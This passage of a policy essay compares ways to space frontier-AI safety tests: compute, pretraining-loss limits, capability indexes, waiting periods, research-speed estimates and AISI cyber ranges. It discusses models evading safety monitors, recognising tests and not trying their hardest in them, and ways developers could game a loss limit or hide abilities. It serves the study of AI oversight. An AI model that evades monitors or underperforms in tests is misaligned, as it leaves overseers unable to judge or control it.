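Other companies chose different spacings. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In its framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. No company had a theory that implied its chosen factor, whether two, four or six.

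Later versions rely less on fixed multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold rise as one trigger for a full assessment, but allowed six months of fine-tuning gains to accumulate instead of three. Its February 2026 version introduced public risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's policy also includes the threshold that Cotra described, which is met when progress reaches twice its earlier pace.

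OpenAI's framework of April 2025 ties testing to events, such as the planned release of a frontier model or a substantial rise in the capability of an agent used inside the company. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets an alert level below each critical level of capability. It allows for more frequent tests or a lower alert level if models might otherwise cross the gap between the two levels before the next test. This is a sensible response to faster progress, provided someone notices the change in pace before that test is due.

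### Computing power

Raw training compute is the easiest measure to use. A weaker tester can audit it without understanding the model, and a developer knows before a training run begins roughly how much it will use. But the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it used to.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If Kaplan's figures include everything the law counts, most of those models fall below its threshold.

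*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as giving models longer to reason. The paper also cited evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's recent loss curve makes that claim look doubtful, but a law based on training compute can fail even if pretraining keeps improving, because developers can improve it without using more operations.

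Effective compute is meant to count gains from better algorithms, which raw compute misses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that never bought another chip would reach a fourfold rise in effective compute in about nine months, but a tester watching only raw compute would never call for a test.

The adjustment for better methods is hard to measure, though. One way is to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same pretraining loss, but that misses gains from reinforcement learning. This is why the three-month clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy mattered. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Their pretraining loss is almost the same, so a rule based on loss would have required no test between them, while testing every three months would have allowed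 three.

### A common limit on loss

In his post of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, and would agree in advance on a concrete milestone for judging this. One milestone he suggested was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Successive limits would then set the pace of further development.

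*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main methods of auditing models to get worse, and models to get better at recognising tests.

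A log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 50 per cent. GPT-4o typically gave it about 40 per cent. Nothing special happens to prediction at 50 per cent, and Pachocki got his window by extrapolating from recent progress, not from a theory of what a model can do at each level.

The window is also narrow enough that, at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models since February 2026, a developer would cross it in less than seven weeks. At the earlier pace, it would have taken eleven months. The time that a spacing of 0.02 allows for testing therefore depends heavily on how fast the loss is falling.

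Pachocki names four difficulties with his proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list and assess for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Loss is difficult to compare between companies.
- A loss figure isn't connected to tests that a developer can act on. It doesn't reveal, for example, whether a model can help someone build a weapon.
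- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero, but a developer can't tell how close it is.

Losses are hard to compare between companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second figure is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. In principle the adjustment is easy, because a tester can divide the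 total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues also think a competent third party could easily make a shared set of test texts.

Progress after pretraining is a much more serious problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used in reply. The table lists them beside the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with the May 2024 version used for GPT-4o.

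| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.2 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. The two indexes aren't on exactly the same scale, but both rank these models in the same order, and Epoch AI's ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap. Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

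Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. The same is true of planted problems. A limit needs an upper bound, because it is meant to guarantee that models on the permitted side aren't too capable.

### Getting round the limit

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out Kaplan's two other objections. First, a developer could very easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Second, limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

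In an extreme example of cheating from Larsen and colleagues, a model never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would have to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Needing these checks removes much of the measure's appeal, which was that a weaker tester could simply read off a number.

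Davidmanheim still thinks the loss of a pretrained model is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

A limit can also lead to a jump when it ends. While it is in place, researchers keep finding better methods that they can't yet use in a large model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the limit lasts six months, the first model after it could have about 2.4 times the effective compute of the last one, with no extra hardware. After a year, the factor would be six, which is more than a full step under Anthropic's 2023 rule. This backlog of methods could also help a rival that steals them. Larsen and colleagues, who call the backlog an *overhang*, suggest limiting research on pretraining methods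 as well, and note that developers could lift the limit gradually.

They also think that further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems without crossing the limit. Even so, they support Pachocki's proposal, because an incomplete limit would still gain some time, obvious cheating would probably come to light, and companies could amend the standard. They still prefer other ways of slowing down. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more negative. He would cap the computing power companies can use, and his second choice is a delay before they deploy new models.

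These are good reasons not to rely on a loss limit alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came after pretraining, so the limit would have missed it. Now that pretraining is improving quickly again, it would catch more of the progress.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but would add three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify them, including for models the public can't use.

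The first could be an index like Epoch AI's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, traces Anthropic's use of such an index to its policy evaluations for Mythos Preview. An index would have correctly ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. However, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, so the auditors are essential because outsiders can't reproduce the score. A company would also have to keep adding harder benchmarks.

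Evading monitors is the most useful of the three for stepwise checking, because it compares the model with its tester. A developer who sets a limit on loss or on an index has to assume that overseers can cope with models up to that score. A test of evasion measures this directly, and the limit rises as the monitors improve. For example, a developer could give a model a forbidden side task and count how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 99 attempts in 100 by one version and 80 by the next, the developer should stop, regardless of the loss. But the result depends on the model trying as hard in the test as it would elsewhere, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests.

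### Steps measured in days

A date is the only stopping point that nobody can manipulate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. His second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

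Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists such a waiting period as one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and pacing the frontier.

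The delays postpone dangerous capabilities by less than their own length. In response to the second essay, the AI Futures Project forecast that the six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about a twentieth of the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so researchers can still learn before January much of what they would have learned after November. The forecast comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days matters less than how far it falls short of six weeks.

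Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the 14-day wait. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer. If runaway self-improvement needs six more generations of Claude, an assumption he considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the waits Amodei proposes for the law would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

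A waiting period has the advantage of setting a minimum *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In Forethought's models, capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which a compulsory wait would prevent. If nothing else took any time, 14-day waits would allow about 26 generations a year, 60-day waits about six and 90-day waits about four. If each generation also doubled some measure of ability, that measure would grow about 67 million-fold in a year with 14-day waits, 64-fold with 60-day waits and 16-fold with 90-day waits.

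These figures are only illustrations, since training also takes time and an older model can continue the research during the wait. They also assume that every generation makes the same gain. Forethought warns that self-improvement could make the jumps between releases larger, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate power. A wait limits how often the jumps come, but not their size. So Forethought's list of possible restrictions includes limits on the monthly rise in capability, pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some approaches. The first two require a way to measure capability, which a fixed wait does not.

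### How fast is the research going?

Kaplan's third measure, the effect of AI on AI research, is the hardest to take. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and models tend to favour their own work. Bias probably doesn't explain all of so large a rise, but the figures don't show how much faster the research went, since Claude might have led the easier projects.

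In its assessment of Anthropic in October, METR tried to measure the acceleration itself. METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted extensively, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning.

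A policy threshold at "twice the old pace" needs a firm estimate, and there isn't one. The estimates discussed earlier run from 1.63 to 4.28, though they don't all use the same period or baseline. If one of them is the right measure, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on which one is chosen, and reasonable analysts choose differently. METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up AI had caused, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine the evidence.

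The speed of progress also takes time to measure. If an index usually rises 15 points a year and the pace doubles, a new model will be less than four points above the old trend after three months. Epoch AI's range for a single model's score often extends about three points either way. The tester might therefore need several more months to be confident that the pace had changed, and the models would keep improving while she waited.

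### A ladder climbed in eight months

A tester can avoid units by arranging tests from easy to hard and recording which ones a model passes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly models progressed to harder ranges.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. By 1 December two models had solved it, working alone.

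| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved it in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved it in all 12 runs |

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the range. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had expected the test to last much longer, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

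AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what the public versions would do against a company that was watching its network. AISI hadn't planted a way in, but it could still mark the models easily because it could see whether they had got in.

The result is a poor measurement of the step, though. The success rate went from zero to 100 per cent between one tested model and the next. Breaking into a network is an all-or-nothing task, so part of that jump may come from the scoring, and a record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got would help to show how much. Eleven successes in 11 runs put GPT-6 Astra's true success rate above about 76 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but don't show how much harder a task it could handle. AISI said the result supports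 OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. The institute now needs another test, and building the last one took longer than OpenAI took to produce a model that passed it.

### A threshold between two test points

Suppose a developer tests a model each time its effective compute has grown fourfold, and a dangerous ability appears suddenly when the compute has only doubled since the last test. The developer will then keep training until the compute has doubled again before anyone tests the model. Each measure would miss something different between tests.

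| Yardstick | What a tester would miss |
|---|---|
| Raw training compute | The whole jump, if it came from better methods |
| Pretraining loss | A jump from reinforcement learning, or a new skill that hardly changes the average loss |
| Capabilities index | A skill that few or none of its benchmarks cover |
| Evasion of monitors | An ability to evade that the model doesn't use in the test |
| Time since the last model | The size of the jump, since a calendar doesn't measure ability |
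| Speed of AI research | The first months of a change, until there is enough data |
| Ladder of tests | Where between two rungs the jump happened, and anything above the top rung |

A wider safety margin gives a warning only if scores start to rise well before the danger level. A sudden jump gives no such sign, so a wider margin may not help. The tester then has to watch the parts of the skill, such as single actions in a long task, and hope that those improve first. This is difficult in Pachocki's window, where he expects important new capabilities but can't name them, so nobody knows which parts to watch.

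The developer can shorten the gaps between tests by testing saved copies of the model during training, as Anthropic's 2023 rule allowed, and by tracking several measures and testing whenever any one of them reaches its next set level. Neither helps if the tests are too easy, so the developer also needs a rule for what to do when a model passes them all. Anthropic set a precedent in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its next risk level. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. Under a rule based on this precedent, a model that solves every problem the tester can grade counts as having crossed the threshold until someone writes a test it fails.
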